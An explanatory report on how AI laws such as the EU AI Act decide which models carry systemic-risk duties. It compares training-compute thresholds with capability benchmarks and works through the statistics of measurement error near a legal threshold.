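# Legal certainty and measurement error in AI duties triggered by capability tests

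## How a measured capability can trigger a legal duty

Governments that regulate advanced AI have to decide which models their rules cover. They can measure something that goes into a model, usually the computation used to train it, or they can test the finished model and regulate it if it shows a stated level of ability. A rule that relies on testing is called a capability trigger. Its advantage is that ability is more closely related to danger than the amount of training computation is. However, test results vary somewhat each time someone runs the test, and they also depend on the software around the model, the tester and the version of the test. If the law sets a threshold, meaning a value at which duties begin, a model close to that value can score above it on one run and below it on another.

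### How an agent test produces a score

An AI agent is a language model connected to software, called a scaffold, that lets it run commands, open files and browse websites. The model only produces text. The scaffold carries out that text as commands, returns the results to the model for its next step, and keeps a memory of earlier steps. An agent test therefore measures the model and scaffold together, even when the published result names only the model.

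SWE-bench Verified, an older coding test, shows how capability tests usually work. *A Proposal to Identify High-Impact Capabilities in General-Purpose AI Models* (Hobbhahn, Hovy and Vanschoren, 2025) puts it forward as one of six candidates for an EU measure of capability. The test has 500 tasks, each taken from a real issue in a public software project. An AI agent receives the project's code and a description of the issue, and works on the code until it submits a repair or runs out of budget. A program then runs a set of checks on the result. A task counts as solved if the checks pass, and the score is the share of tasks solved.

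Two attempts at the same task can end differently because a language model usually picks each word partly at random. An early difference, such as which file the agent opens first, can change the rest of the attempt. Testers therefore often allow several attempts, and must then choose how to combine the results.

The scoring rule can determine whether a model crosses a legal threshold. Suppose that a model always solves 143 of 500 tasks, never solves 133, and solves each of the other 224 on half of its attempts. Its average success rate is 51% (143 plus half of 224, divided by 500). If the tester allows two attempts at each task and counts the task as solved when either one works, the same model's expected score is 62%. If both must work, it is 40%. A legal threshold of "50%" is therefore incomplete without a test protocol, which specifies the tasks, prompts, tools, budget, number of runs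 and scoring. The protocol must also cover elicitation, the effort that testers put into getting a model to show its full ability, since a tester who spends a week improving the prompts and tools will usually get more out of a model than one who spends an afternoon.

### From a score to a duty

To base a duty on a capability score, a legislature needs a threshold, a tester and a consequence. The tester follows the protocol and obtains a score, which the developer or an authority compares with the threshold. If the score reaches the threshold, the model enters a regulated class, and the developer takes on the duties the statute attaches to that class. In the EU, these include evaluating the model for serious risks, reducing those risks, reporting serious incidents and securing the model against theft.

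Comparing a model's score with a threshold can give the wrong result because scores vary from run to run. The model above has a true success rate of 51%, meaning the average that a tester would get over a very large number of runs under the same protocol. Its 224 uncertain tasks behave like coin tosses, so the number of solved tasks has a standard deviation of √(224 × ½ × ½), or about 7.5 tasks, which is 1.5 percentage points on a test of 500 tasks. If the threshold is 50%, it lies one point, or two thirds of a standard deviation, below the true rate. Under a normal distribution, about 25% of single runs would then wrongly put the model below the threshold. Two testers who each ran the test once would disagree about the model's legal status 38% of the time.

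A wrong result becomes much less likely as the true rate moves away from the threshold. At a true rate of 53%, only about 2% of single runs fall below it. Averaging over n runs also helps, because it reduces the standard deviation to 1.5/√n points. With nine runs that is half a point, and the 51% model then scores below the threshold only about 2% of the time. But repetition is useful only if the tester has to report every run. If the developer of the 51% model runs the test three times and submits the lowest score, that score has a 58% chance of being below the threshold. Averaging also doesn't remove an error that all the runs share, such as one caused by a scaffold that works badly with the model.

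One of the two possible classification errors is a false positive. A model with a true rate of 49% has the same one-in-four chance of scoring above the line. If it does, its developer takes on duties that the legislature did not intend for it. The developer pays for evaluations, security and paperwork, and may have to delay a release. A small firm may drop the model altogether. The authority also spends staff time on a model that did not need it.

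When the 51% model scores 49%, it is a false negative. The developer saves money and other people bear the risk, because the law does not require anyone to look for dangerous abilities before release, guard the model, or report what goes wrong afterwards. If the model can help with a cyberattack or a pathogen, the harm could be very large and irreversible. This is the main reason to give false negatives more weight than false positives.

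Near the threshold, though, the asymmetry between false negatives and false positives is weaker than it sounds. A legislature that exempts models at 49% from the duties can hardly regard one at 51% as a catastrophe. But a firm whose model scores just above the threshold bears the full compliance costs, since the duties do not shrink with the margin. The most worrying false negatives probably come from large errors, where poor elicitation makes a model far above the threshold appear safely below it.

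### The law in December 2026

The EU's AI Act is the leading example of a capability trigger in force. The European Parliament's briefing *AI Act* (2025, last updated October 2026) says that the Act regulates AI systems according to their risks and general-purpose AI models according to their capabilities. A general-purpose model can competently perform a wide range of distinct tasks, and the category includes the large language models behind current chatbots and agents. Such a model carries extra duties if it belongs to the class "with systemic risk", which is defined by high-impact capabilities.

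Point 64 of *Article 3*, in the European Commission's online edition of the AI Act, defines high-impact capabilities as those that equal or surpass the capabilities "recorded in the most advanced general-purpose AI models". This is an odd definition for a rule meant to sort models into two groups, because it contains no number and the threshold rises whenever a developer releases a stronger model. A firm therefore cannot work out today where it will stand next year. Read literally, the definition also excludes a model slightly behind the leader, which is unlikely to be the intention. How close counts as a match depends on how finely the available tests can distinguish two models. The word "recorded" implies that somebody has measured the leading models, but the definition doesn't specify whose measurements count.

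*Article 51*, in the Commission's edition as consolidated to 27 July 2026, provides two routes into the class:

- Under paragraph 1(a), a model belongs to it if it has high-impact capabilities, which the assessor must establish with "appropriate technical tools and methodologies", benchmarks among them.
- Under paragraph 1(b), a model belongs to it if the Commission decides that its capabilities or impact are equivalent. The Commission can act on its own initiative or after an alert from a scientific panel, and it must have regard to a list of criteria in Annex XIII.

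Under paragraph 2, the law presumes that a model has high-impact capabilities if its training took more than 10^25 floating-point operations (single steps of arithmetic on numbers with a decimal point). The developer must notify the Commission within two weeks and, under *Article 52*, may argue against the classification. A model below the threshold can still qualify on its abilities under paragraph 1(a). The threshold therefore gives some certainty to developers of models above it, but less to developers of strong models below it.

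*Recital 111* (Commission's edition), which sets out the reasons for the rule, calls compute "one of the relevant approximations for model capabilities" and says that benchmarks should supplement it. Any threshold or benchmark should strongly predict a model's generality, capabilities and associated risk. The recital also accepts that the full range of a model's abilities may be better understood once it is on the market or once other firms start working with it. This makes classification difficult, because a test that a developer runs before release may miss abilities that users find later.

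Annex XIII, available in the law firm Mishcon de Reya's *Criteria for the designation of general-purpose AI models with systemic risk*, has seven entries. Three concern how the model is made, namely its number of parameters, the quality or size of its data, and its training compute. A fourth covers the kinds of input and output it handles, such as text, images or biological sequences. Two concern its reach, and one of these contains the only number in the annex, a presumption of high market impact once 10,000 registered business users in the EU have access. The remaining entry, point (e), concerns ability. It directs the Commission to benchmarks and evaluations, including how many tasks the model can do without further training, how well it learns new ones, its "level of autonomy and scalability", and the tools it can access. A model has no tools until someone connects it to them, so point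 (e) extends somewhat beyond the trained model itself.

Neither the article nor the annex names a benchmark or gives a passing score. Article 51(3) empowers the Commission to amend the thresholds and supplement the benchmarks through delegated acts, a form of secondary legislation, but the Commission has not treated this as urgent. In February, LexisNexis' *EU Commission sets 2026 priorities for AI Act secondary legislation* (2026) reported that an internal Commission note listed a review of the compute threshold among the year's priorities and work on the criteria for systemic risk among the items to set aside. Two months later, Bertuzzi (2026) reported in *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* that the Commission had still not committed to updating the compute threshold, although tens of models were likely to pass it within months.

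In July the EU legislature amended the Act extensively through *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) but did not change the definition of high-impact capabilities, Article 51 or Annex XIII. According to the European Parliament briefing, as of October the Commission had not asked the European standards bodies for any standard on general-purpose models. For now, the EU has a capability trigger in law, but in practice a compute threshold mostly determines how models are classified. The uncertainty matters in practice because the Commission's AI Office gained its enforcement powers over general-purpose models on 2 August 2026. It sent developers its first formal requests for information on 24 August, as Mätzler describes in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*.

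In the United States, California, New York and Illinois have enacted laws on frontier AI, meaning the most advanced models. The American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) lists their common elements as transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting. California's law, SB 53, defines its scope by compute and revenue. It applies to developers of models trained with more than 10^26 operations and places heavier duties on those with annual revenue above $500 million. Capability tests play a role only after that, in the safety framework that each large developer must write for itself. New York and Illinois later adopted frameworks that Ziosi's *Trust but Verify* (2026) calls similar.

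### Three legal ideas

Disputes about a threshold that depends on a test will draw on three legal ideas, one of them European and two American.

Legal certainty is a general principle of EU law under which rules must be clear and precise enough for people to foresee what the law requires of them. The EU legislature acted on that concern when it rewrote the Act's definition of a "safety component" in the July 2026 regulation, reasoning that providers could not tell from the old wording whether their systems qualified.

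American courts can strike down a law as vague if ordinary people must guess at its meaning, or if it gives officials so little guidance that they can enforce it as they please. A 50% threshold is a precise number, but it may still be vague if developers have no protocol for measuring whether a model reaches it.

The U.S. Constitution's guarantee of due process bars government from taking a person's life, liberty or property without fair procedure, which normally includes notice and a chance to be heard. The main benefit for a developer whose model scored 50.4% would be the chance to see how the tester got that figure and to contest it.

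### Four views

Some people would avoid the measurement problem by tying duties to inputs that a firm can count, above all training compute. Others would keep the capability trigger but have the law fix one official test, whose result would determine whether a model is covered. A third, more precautionary approach is to treat a model as above the capability threshold until tests rule that out, so any uncertainty counts against the developer. A fourth is to have an authority weigh all the evidence about each model and decide case by case.

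## The view that duties should rest on countable inputs such as training compute

A developer usually knows how much computation a training run will use before it starts, because a leading model needs tens of thousands of chips and a large budget, and the run has to be planned in detail. The developer can therefore compare the planned figure with a legal limit before training begins. In *Legal Considerations for Defining “Frontier Model”*, the Institute for Law and AI, a research organisation, counts this among the main attractions of compute thresholds. Others can also verify the figure afterwards. Nobody can measure a model's capabilities until the model exists, and good benchmarks for general-purpose models are very hard to build. The institute adds that unclear scope is expensive, because some firms comply with duties that do not apply to them, others break the law by accident, and more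 disputes end up in court.

Heim and Koessler (2024), in *Training Compute Thresholds*, likewise prefer easily measured quantities because they give legal certainty about which models a rule covers. They add that a developer can lower a model's score on a particular benchmark without making the model much weaker, but with a given training method it can't cut compute without losing ability. Outsiders such as cloud companies can also check the amount from how many chips a customer used and for how long, without seeing the model or its training data. The count also stays the same when a tester rewrites a prompt or repairs a scaffold.

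Revenue is even easier to establish, since companies already calculate it for their accounts, but it is only loosely related to what any one model can do. Spending is harder to establish because it can depend on the assumed price of compute. SB 1047, a California bill that the governor vetoed in 2024, covered models that took more than 10^26 operations and cost more than $100 million to train, at average cloud prices when training began. The Institute for Law and AI thought that any run of that size would cost more than $100 million. Heim and Koessler estimated the cost at about $70 million, using what they call an optimistic assumption of $1.80 an hour to rent an Nvidia H100 chip. The same run would cost more than $100 million at $2.60 an hour. A developer could therefore know its compute exactly and still be unsure whether it had passed the spending limit.

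### Compute as a first filter

Heim and Koessler call training compute a very crude proxy for risk and argue that it should not be the only test. They think cruder measures should carry lighter and more provisional duties. In their view, a developer that crosses a compute threshold should have to notify the authorities and evaluate its model. The results should then mostly determine which safeguards the developer needs, and it should be able to drop precautions that prove unnecessary. The law review article *The role of compute thresholds for AI governance* also treats compute as a filter and a trigger for further scrutiny.

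Even supporters of capability triggers have a reason to accept a compute filter, because somebody has to decide which models to test. Transformer's opinion piece *Abandon compute thresholds at your peril* argues that testing every new model for dangerous abilities would be slow and expensive, especially for start-ups, and that most of the models tested would plainly have none. The number of users is a poor substitute for compute because it is known only after release.

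Used this way, compute makes it certain which developers must test their models, but not which will face further duties, because those depend on test scores, which are subject to measurement error. The certainty argument is therefore strongest for light duties such as notification. The EU's 10^25 threshold also triggers heavier ones, including duties to reduce risks and secure the model. Heim and Koessler reconcile this with their own view by suggesting that codes of practice can vary the safeguards according to evaluation results.

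### Counting the operations

In July 2025 the European Commission published its non-binding *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models*, which explain how to count training compute. Commission vice-president Henna Virkkunen presented them as "providing legal certainty", according to EUbusiness' *Brussels publishes guidelines for providers of general purpose AI models*. The guidelines allow a developer to use any reasonably accurate method, and they describe two.

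The first works from the hardware:

C = N × L × H × U

Here C is the training compute, N the number of chips, L the time in seconds for which they run, H their peak speed in operations per second, and U the share of that speed they actually reach. The second works from the model's design. For some large language models it comes to roughly

C ≈ 6 × P × D

where P is the number of parameters (the numerical values that training adjusts) and D is the number of tokens, or word fragments, in the training data. A model with 100 billion parameters trained on 15 trillion tokens would take about 9 × 10^24 operations, just under the EU threshold.

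Utilisation, U, is a likely source of error in the hardware method. In one of the Commission's worked examples, a developer used H100 chips for 370,000 chip-hours. The Commission assumes that the chips ran at half their peak speed, which gives 6.5 × 10^23 operations. If they ran at 35% of peak speed, the total would be about 30% lower. A developer can take U from its logs, but an outsider may have to guess it.

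The Commission accepts an estimate if the developer judges it accurate to within 30% of the reported figure. The developer must give the figure to two significant digits and document its assumptions and uncertainties. It makes its first estimate before the main training run and notifies the Commission if the estimate reaches the threshold. A developer that expects to use 9.9 × 10^24 operations does not have to notify the Commission at that stage, even though the true total could be almost 1.3 × 10^25, but it must keep monitoring the count.

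With a 30% margin of error, a model estimated at between about 7.7 × 10^24 and 1.4 × 10^25 operations could be on either side of the threshold. That range is wide, but it need not contain many models. If models were spread evenly on a logarithmic scale between 10^24 and 10^26 operations, about 13% would fall within it, though the share would be higher if developers aimed to finish just below the threshold. The compute used to train leading models has also been growing four- to fivefold a year, so a 30% difference equals about two months of growth. Heim and Koessler cite this growth as a reason not to worry much about the exact method of calculation.

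Disagreement about what to count can matter more than arithmetic errors. Heim and Koessler would count only pre-training, the long first phase in which a model learns from a large body of data. When they wrote, the later phases usually added about 1% to the compute. Erben, Negele and colleagues (2025), in an external study for the Commission's Joint Research Centre also called *Training Compute Thresholds*, report that the Chinese company DeepSeek put about 20% of the compute for its R1 model into those later phases. If the developer of the 9 × 10^24 model did the same, the model's total would be 1.1 × 10^25. The model would then be below the threshold under Heim and Koessler's definition but above it under the EU's, which includes the later phases.

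The Commission has settled several such questions. If a developer generates 100 private training examples and keeps the best ten, it must count the compute for all 100. It may leave out failed experiments, safety tests, and the compute used to generate publicly accessible synthetic data. These rules make the count more predictable, but Erben and colleagues still found no standard method that works across different kinds of model and training. They recommend that developers report results from both the hardware method and the design method, so that a large gap between the two reveals a mistake or a false report. They also warn that the Commission's legal power to obtain data from cloud companies is unclear. Some outside checks on the count may therefore be technically possible but lack a secure legal basis.

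### Training a strong model below the limit

A developer can also count training compute correctly and still produce a stronger model than expected for that amount. *Defending Compute Thresholds Against Legal Loopholes* (Pistillo and Villalobos, 2025) examines four kinds of technique that allow this. The paper predates the Commission's guidance, which closes some of the gaps.

| Technique | Pistillo and Villalobos' estimate of its effect | Treatment in the EU count |
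|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning: further training on selected data | About 2% better performance once it reaches 14.4% of the original compute | Counted |
| Model reuse: an existing model helps to teach a new one, as in distillation | Up to about 10 times less training compute | Training of a parent model used in distillation not counted |
| Model expansion: enlarging a trained model and continuing its training | 20–76% less training compute | Earlier training counted, with no correction for the saving |
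| More compute for each answer when the model is in use | About 100 times less training compute, for 100 to 1,000 times more in use | Not counted |

If the tenfold saving from distillation is right, a developer could use 5 × 10^24 operations, half the EU threshold, to produce the equal of a model that would need 5 × 10^25 from scratch. That error is far larger than the 30% margin. The savings estimates are rough, because Pistillo and Villalobos took them from experiments that weren't designed to measure them. They show what developers could do, but they aren't evidence that any firm has used these methods to escape regulation. Developers have good commercial reasons to use all four methods regardless of regulation.

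The loopholes give the developer of the distilled model legal certainty, perhaps more than anyone else has in this area of law. The public bears the measurement error, because a strong model escapes the presumption. The developer's certainty lasts only as long as the exclusion does. The Commission has said that its list of exclusions may change, and only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively. Erben and colleagues expect a long contest over how to define compute, because each definition gives developers a reason to find designs that comply with its wording but defeat its purpose.

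### How a fixed number comes to catch the wrong models

The main objection to a compute threshold is that a fixed number covers different models as the technology changes. When Heim and Koessler wrote in July 2024, only a handful of models seemed to be above 10^25 operations. By the end of that year, Pistillo and Villalobos put the number at around 20, and Bertuzzi expected tens more to cross the threshold in 2026. Many of these models are no longer among the most advanced. Erben and colleagues recommend raising the threshold to 10^26 because the current one would include older models that probably pose no systemic risk. They aim to cover the top 10 to 20 models.

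Better algorithms, by contrast, reduce the compute needed for a given ability. *The role of compute thresholds for AI governance* cites an estimate that improvements in language-model algorithms are equivalent to doubling compute every nine months. At that rate, the compute needed falls by a factor of 16 in three years. A model that took 10^25 operations in 2023 would take about 6 × 10^23 in 2026, far below the threshold. A regulator therefore has reason to lower the threshold if it wants to cover a fixed level of danger, but to raise it if it wants to cover the leading models.

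The EU definition is aimed at the leading models, so as the compute threshold ages, more developers above it will have good grounds to contest their classification. When a developer does so, the Commission considers the model's achieved or forecast benchmark scores as well as how far it exceeds the threshold. The developer has to supply the evidence, and its duties continue in the meantime. More developers' final status will therefore depend on capability evidence. They will still know whether they are presumed to be covered, but they will be less and less certain whether that classification will stand.

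American export controls used a similar threshold in the 1990s, defining a supercomputer by the number of operations it could theoretically perform each second. According to the Institute for Law and AI, ordinary commercial computers soon reached the limit, and the Clinton administration had to raise it repeatedly. Eventually the unit of measurement became obsolete, and for several years the controls were ineffective at best.

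### Amending the number

Defenders of compute thresholds can reply that a government can change a number openly, with the old value, the new value and the date of the change visible to everyone, and that this is harder when a testing body revises its prompts or scaffold. The Commission made such a change in 2025 to a different threshold, the one that indicates whether a model counts as general-purpose. Its consultation draft proposed 10^22 operations, according to Orrick's *EU Commission* (2025), a law firm's comparison of the two versions. The final guidance, published less than three months after the consultation opened, has 10^23. The Commission explained that the smaller models it had first used as examples came from non-commercial researchers and did not represent those the Act should cover.

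The 10^25 threshold has proved harder to change, although the Commission can amend it. In July 2025 Bertuzzi reported in *EU countries will soon be informed on updating ‘systemic’ AI model threshold* that France and Germany wanted a higher threshold to ease the burden on their own firms. The computer scientist Yoshua Bengio and other experts also supported a revision. The Commission planned to brief member states that September, but the threshold had not changed when enforcement began a year later.

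This delay weakens the reply. A developer planning a run of 3 × 10^25 operations for 2027 can calculate the run's compute well enough but can't tell whether the limit will be 10^25 or 10^26 by then. The power to amend the limit gives developers little certainty unless they know when the Commission will use that power.

In the United States, the difficulties of updating a compute threshold are more procedural. The Institute for Law and AI notes that a federal agency normally has to publish a proposed change and answer public comments, which can take several months to several years. White House review can add several more months. Since the Supreme Court's 2024 *Loper Bright* decision, courts no longer have to defer to an agency's reasonable reading of an ambiguous statute, so Congress would be wise to give the agency explicit power to update the definition. Even then, an agency with the power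 to change the number of operations might not be allowed to switch to a better measure.

Erben and colleagues suggest reviewing the EU threshold twice a year, which would at least give developers known dates to plan around. They also suggest tying it to the largest known training run, for instance at a tenth of that run's compute. The threshold would then keep up with the technology without action by the Commission. However, a developer's legal position would depend on how much compute its largest competitor had used, and leading companies often keep that figure secret.

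## The view that the law should fix one official test

A capability test could give developers some of the certainty of a compute count if an authority published one protocol that everyone had to follow. Some randomness would remain in the scores, but testers can estimate it and reduce it with more questions or more runs.

Current rules leave the details of testing mostly open. Article 55 of the AI Act requires developers of models with systemic risk to evaluate them under "standardised protocols", but *Towards More Standardized AI Evaluation* (2026) notes that the Act gives little guidance on what such an evaluation should involve. The Act also requires high-risk AI systems to be accurate, and *Is your AI Model Accurate Enough?* (2026) expects the coming European standards for that duty to cover procedure and leave the key measurement choices to developers. The US National Institute of Standards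 and Technology (NIST) runs something closer to an official test, though no legal duty depends on the results. PYMNTS's *NIST Launches AI Model Evaluation Program to Benchmark Performance* describes a programme, announced in July 2026, that uses common data and scoring and keeps the questions hidden from developers.

The most detailed plan for an official test is the capability proposal by Hobbhahn and colleagues. The Joint Research Centre, the European Commission's science service, published it in October 2025 in a collection of six external studies. The proposal does not state the Commission's position, and Hobbhahn and colleagues leave open whether their method is suitable for classifying models under Article 51.

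### From four tests to one number

Hobbhahn and colleagues want tests that are widely accepted, general, public, and still hard enough to separate the best models. They also want each test to take at most roughly $1,000 and three days of a skilled person's time. Their worked example uses four of the six tests they propose. The question counts come from *SCORE* (2025) for MMLU-Pro, Epoch AI's *MATH Level 5* for MATH-level-5, and *Reasoning with Sampling* (2026) for the other two.

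| Test | Content | Questions | GPT-4o's score | Weight in the formula | Standard uncertainty it adds |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU-Pro | Multiple-choice questions in 14 subjects | 12,032 | 73.5% | 2.60 | 0.010 |
| GPQA-diamond | Graduate-level science questions | 198 | 43.9% | 3.27 | 0.115 |
| MATH-level-5 | The hardest problems in a set from mathematics competitions | 1,324 | 47.6% | 2.30 | 0.032 |
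| HumanEval | Short programming problems | 164 | 90.2% | 1.98 | 0.046 |

The weights come from principal component analysis, a method for summarising several related measurements in fewer numbers. If each test is an axis of a graph, each model is a point, and the analysis finds the direction in which the points are most spread out. Models that do well on one test mostly do well on the others, so this direction runs roughly from weak models to strong ones. Hobbhahn and colleagues treat a model's position along it as a measure of general ability.

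To calculate that position, the tester takes the model's score x on each test, subtracts the average m of the models in the reference table, and divides by their spread s. The tester then multiplies each result by the share c that the analysis gives to that test, and adds them up:

Score = Σ c × (x − m) / s

With the values from a table of 33 models, this becomes

Score = 2.60x₁ + 3.27x₂ + 2.30x₃ + 1.98x₄ − 5.25

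where x₁ to x₄ are the model's scores on the four tests, in the order of the table above, written as fractions between 0 and 1. A model that matches the table's average on every test scores zero. The four shares are almost equal, but GPQA-diamond has the largest weight in the final formula because the models' scores on it are closest together, and dividing by a small spread makes each point count for more.

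The single number accounts for only 69% of the variation in the standardised scores, and Hobbhahn and colleagues concede that nobody has fully shown what it means. A model that is unusually strong in one field may still get a modest score. Raising HumanEval from 80% to 100%, for instance, adds only 0.4 to the total. They also warn that the number can be no more general than the tests behind it, and that a programming test would be a poor measure of biological ability.

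The threshold is the score of a reference model that the regulator considers borderline. The example uses OpenAI's GPT-4o, which scores 0.99, and nine of the 33 models reach that level. Hobbhahn and colleagues acknowledge that this choice was arbitrary, and by July 2025 they thought OpenAI's o1 or Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 would be more realistic. If the reference model were o1-preview, an early version of o1, the threshold would be 2.79 and only two models would reach it. Hobbhahn and colleagues recommend revising the tests and thresholds every six months. In 2025 they already suspected that HumanEval was too easy to separate the leading models.

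A developer of a weak model would not need to run everything, because the proposal has three steps:

1. The developer runs MMLU-Pro. A model below 65% is outside the class.
2. The developer runs GPQA-diamond and MATH-level-5. A model below 40% and 45% "respectively" is outside the class.
3. The developer runs the remaining tests, and the regulator's formula gives the total.

Hobbhahn and colleagues offer these percentages only as illustrations, but the wording of the second step would matter in a statute. It does not make clear whether a model leaves the class by missing one mark or only by missing both. A model that scores 80% on MMLU-Pro, 39% on GPQA-diamond, 60% on MATH-level-5 and 95% on HumanEval has a total of 1.37, well above the threshold, but it would never reach the third step if missing one mark were enough.

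Rounding causes a similar problem. The published formula uses rounded weights and gives GPT-4o a score of 0.98, so GPT-4o would miss the threshold based on its own scores. A legislature can easily fix both defects by drafting more carefully, which is one attraction of an official test.

Under the protocol, the tester asks the model to reason step by step on the four question-and-answer tests and gives it no worked examples. The temperature, which controls how randomly the model picks its words, is 1. The tester runs MMLU-Pro once and the other three tests three times each, then averages the runs. Hobbhahn and colleagues suggest that the regulator could also supply the software.

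### The error on GPT-4o's score

Hobbhahn and colleagues give no margin of error for the total, but the number of questions in each test makes a first estimate possible. If a model answers a share p of N questions correctly, and those questions are a random sample of many similar ones, the standard uncertainty of p is at most about √(p(1 − p)/N). Standard uncertainty, written u, is the standard deviation that describes the doubt about a measured value. For GPT-4o on GPQA-diamond it is √(0.439 × 0.561/198), or 3.5 percentage points. Multiplying by the weight of 3.27 gives 0.115, the figure in the table. The four contributions combine as

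u = √(0.010² + 0.115² + 0.032² + 0.046²) ≈ 0.129

A 95% interval extends 1.96 standard uncertainties each way, so the score is 0.99 ± 0.25. A margin of 0.25 is equivalent to a change of about 2.5 percentage points on all four tests at once. Three other models in the table are within 0.25 of the threshold: Qwen2.5-72B at 1.11, Mistral Large at 0.94 and GPT-4o mini at 0.80.

GPQA-diamond accounts for about 80% of the variance because it has the largest weight and only 198 questions. If it had 2,000 questions of the same kind, the margin would fall to ±0.13.

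The estimate changes if the law fixes the question set, because it no longer matters that GPT-4o might have done better or worse on a different set of 198 science questions. The remaining error comes from differences between runs. It is greatest if all the questions in a test are equally hard for the model and each answer is a matter of chance. In that case, averaging three runs divides the variance by three for every test except MMLU-Pro, and the margin is ±0.15.

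Both margins are upper limits, and a model can't reach both. The first assumes that the model always gets the same questions right, so that repeating the test changes nothing. The second assumes that no question is harder for it than any other. Data on real models suggest the first assumption is closer to the truth. Zhou, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *How Much Can Repeated Running Buy?*, gave 99 programming problems to 16 models five times each. On average, a model got the same result on all five runs for about 80% of the problems. With the study's median split between variation across questions and variation across runs, GPT-4o's margin would be about ±0.23 if the questions are a sample and ±0.07 if they are fixed. The second figure is probably too low for this protocol, because the study mostly used a temperature of 0.3, at which answers vary less than at 1.

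### What exactly the law measures

The right margin depends on the measurand, the exact quantity a measurement is supposed to find. NIST's *New Report* (2026) distinguishes a model's accuracy on the questions in a test from its accuracy on the wider universe of similar questions, and notes that two models can differ significantly on the first but not on the second. A law could choose either as its measurand, or go further and make the result of one official test conclusive.

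| What decides a model's legal status | What can cause error | 95% margin for GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|
| Its ability on questions of this kind | Choice of questions and differences between runs | Up to ±0.25 |
| Its long-run average on the official questions | Differences between runs | Up to ±0.15 |
| The result of one official test | Nothing, by definition | None |

The AI Act's definition of high-impact capabilities does not refer to a fixed list of questions. The larger margin of error therefore applies, because a developer just above the threshold could argue that another equally good set of questions would put its model below it. The smaller margin would apply if the Commission used its power to supplement the benchmarks and made the score itself the criterion. But if the score created only a presumption, as training compute above 10^25 operations does now, evidence about other questions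 would again be relevant when a developer contested it.

A fixed question set gives more legal certainty but doesn't make the test a better guide to danger. Wang (2025), in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, compares the fixed set to a driving theory test whose questions are public. Someone who has learned the answers passes, and the only noise is the variation between attempts. Wang thinks this is the wrong model for most AI tests, because their users care about the underlying ability. A legislature worried about cyberattacks or pathogens surely does too. If it fixes the questions anyway, the ±0.25 remains as a mismatch between the regulated score and the ability it cares about. Some developers will have duties because the official questions happened to suit their models, while developers of some stronger models will escape them.

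Whether the questions are treated as fixed or as a sample also determines whether extra testing is worth the money. If they are fixed, running each of the three smaller tests twelve times instead of three would cut the maximum margin from ±0.15 to about ±0.08. If they are a sample, extra runs narrow the margin much less. Zhou and colleagues calculate that, for the median model in their study, even unlimited runs would give a margin only 14% narrower than a single run would. They also found that a common shortcut, counting every run of every question as a separate observation, gives a margin about half as wide as it should be for new questions and twice as wide as it should be for fixed ones. A protocol therefore has to specify how to calculate the margin as well as how to run the test.

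The legislature should also write the threshold as a number. If the law instead covered any model "at least as capable as GPT-4o", the error in GPT-4o's score would matter too. For two models with separate errors of ±0.25, the margin on the difference is ±0.36. Testing both on the same questions narrows the margin, because a question that is hard for one is often hard for the other. Wang found that the variance of the difference is then usually close to that of a single model's score, which would bring the margin back to about ±0.25.

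Hobbhahn and colleagues tested whether noise changes the order in which their method ranks models, but not whether it moves a model across the threshold. In the mildest version, they added random errors with a standard deviation of 2.5 points to every test score. This produces an uncertainty of 0.129 in the total, the same as the estimate above for sampled questions. Only about 9 of the 528 pairs of models swapped places. This is good evidence that the method can rank models, but even one swap matters for a legal trigger if one of the two models is the reference. They call their analysis preliminary and say that a more rigorous one is needed.

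A fixed question set clearly makes repeat results more consistent for a model close to the threshold. If Mistral Large's true average on the official questions were its recorded 0.94, repeating the protocol would put it above the threshold at most 25% of the time, and perhaps 9% of the time with the split that Zhou and colleagues measured. If the questions could also change, it would score above the threshold about a third of the time.

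### When the protocol itself is wrong

DeepSeek's R1 model, which reasons at length before answering, scored −2.66 in the example, third from the bottom. It kept running out of tokens before it could submit an answer. DeepSeek's V3 model scored 1.83. The difference of 4.5 is about 18 times the ±0.25 margin, and further runs with the same settings would have reproduced the gap.

Hobbhahn and colleagues report this failure and describe the whole example as a mock-up that a real regulator would have to improve on. It still shows a risk of binding protocols, because if a statute had contained the faulty setting, DeepSeek would have been certain that R1 was exempt. They argue that an official test needs only the relative strength of models, so it does not have to bring out each model's best performance. But that works only if the protocol holds all models back to a similar degree, and a limit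 that is ample for one design can severely restrict another. Their list of settings fixes the prompts, temperature and runs but not the maximum length of an answer, which caused the failure here.

Other errors in the table are less obvious. For example, it lists Llama-2-7b, a small, older Meta model, at 73.3% on the hardest mathematics problems, slightly above o1-preview. That score is almost certainly wrong, and may be one of the few missing values that Hobbhahn and colleagues estimated. Such errors also affect the weights, which come from the same table, although the ranking stayed nearly the same when Hobbhahn and colleagues removed ten models at random. A regulator would need a way to correct the protocol quickly, and each correction could change a developer's legal position.

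The protocol is least complete for agents. Hobbhahn and colleagues want to include agent tests but leave them out of the worked formula. They suggest a scaffold with tools for running commands, running Python code and editing files, but don't specify the number of runs. To save money, they would use only 50 of the 500 tasks in SWE-bench Verified. At a score of 50%, the sampling error on 50 tasks is about ±14 percentage points, compared with ±4.4 on all 500. An agent test that small can separate very different models, but it can't support a precise threshold on its own.

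### Adding a safety trigger

Even an exact measure of general ability is an imperfect guide to danger. Vanschoren (2025), in *The Role of AI Safety Benchmarks in Evaluating Systemic Risks*, argues that a model behind the leaders on general tests may still help with a cyberattack or a nuclear attack. Vanschoren therefore proposes a "dual-trigger" framework that combines the capability score with tests for specific harms.

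Testing would have two tiers. All general-purpose models would take cheap capability tests and quick checks for harmful manipulation and for loss of control, in which people can no longer oversee or stop a model acting by itself. A model that scored below the capability threshold and showed no warning signs in the quick checks would usually need no further safety tests. Stronger models, and those meant for sensitive uses such as medical diagnosis, would also take more expensive tests for particular risks, such as cyberattacks and biological weapons.

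Vanschoren doesn't settle whether either trigger is enough to classify a model or both are necessary, and the choice changes the effect of measurement error. Suppose that each test has a one-in-four chance of putting a model on the wrong side of its threshold, and that the errors are independent. If either trigger is enough, a model just below both thresholds has a 44% chance of being classified by mistake. If both are necessary, a model just above both has a 44% chance of not being classified. A legislature that adds a second test in order to miss fewer dangerous models should therefore make either trigger enough, and accept more false positives.

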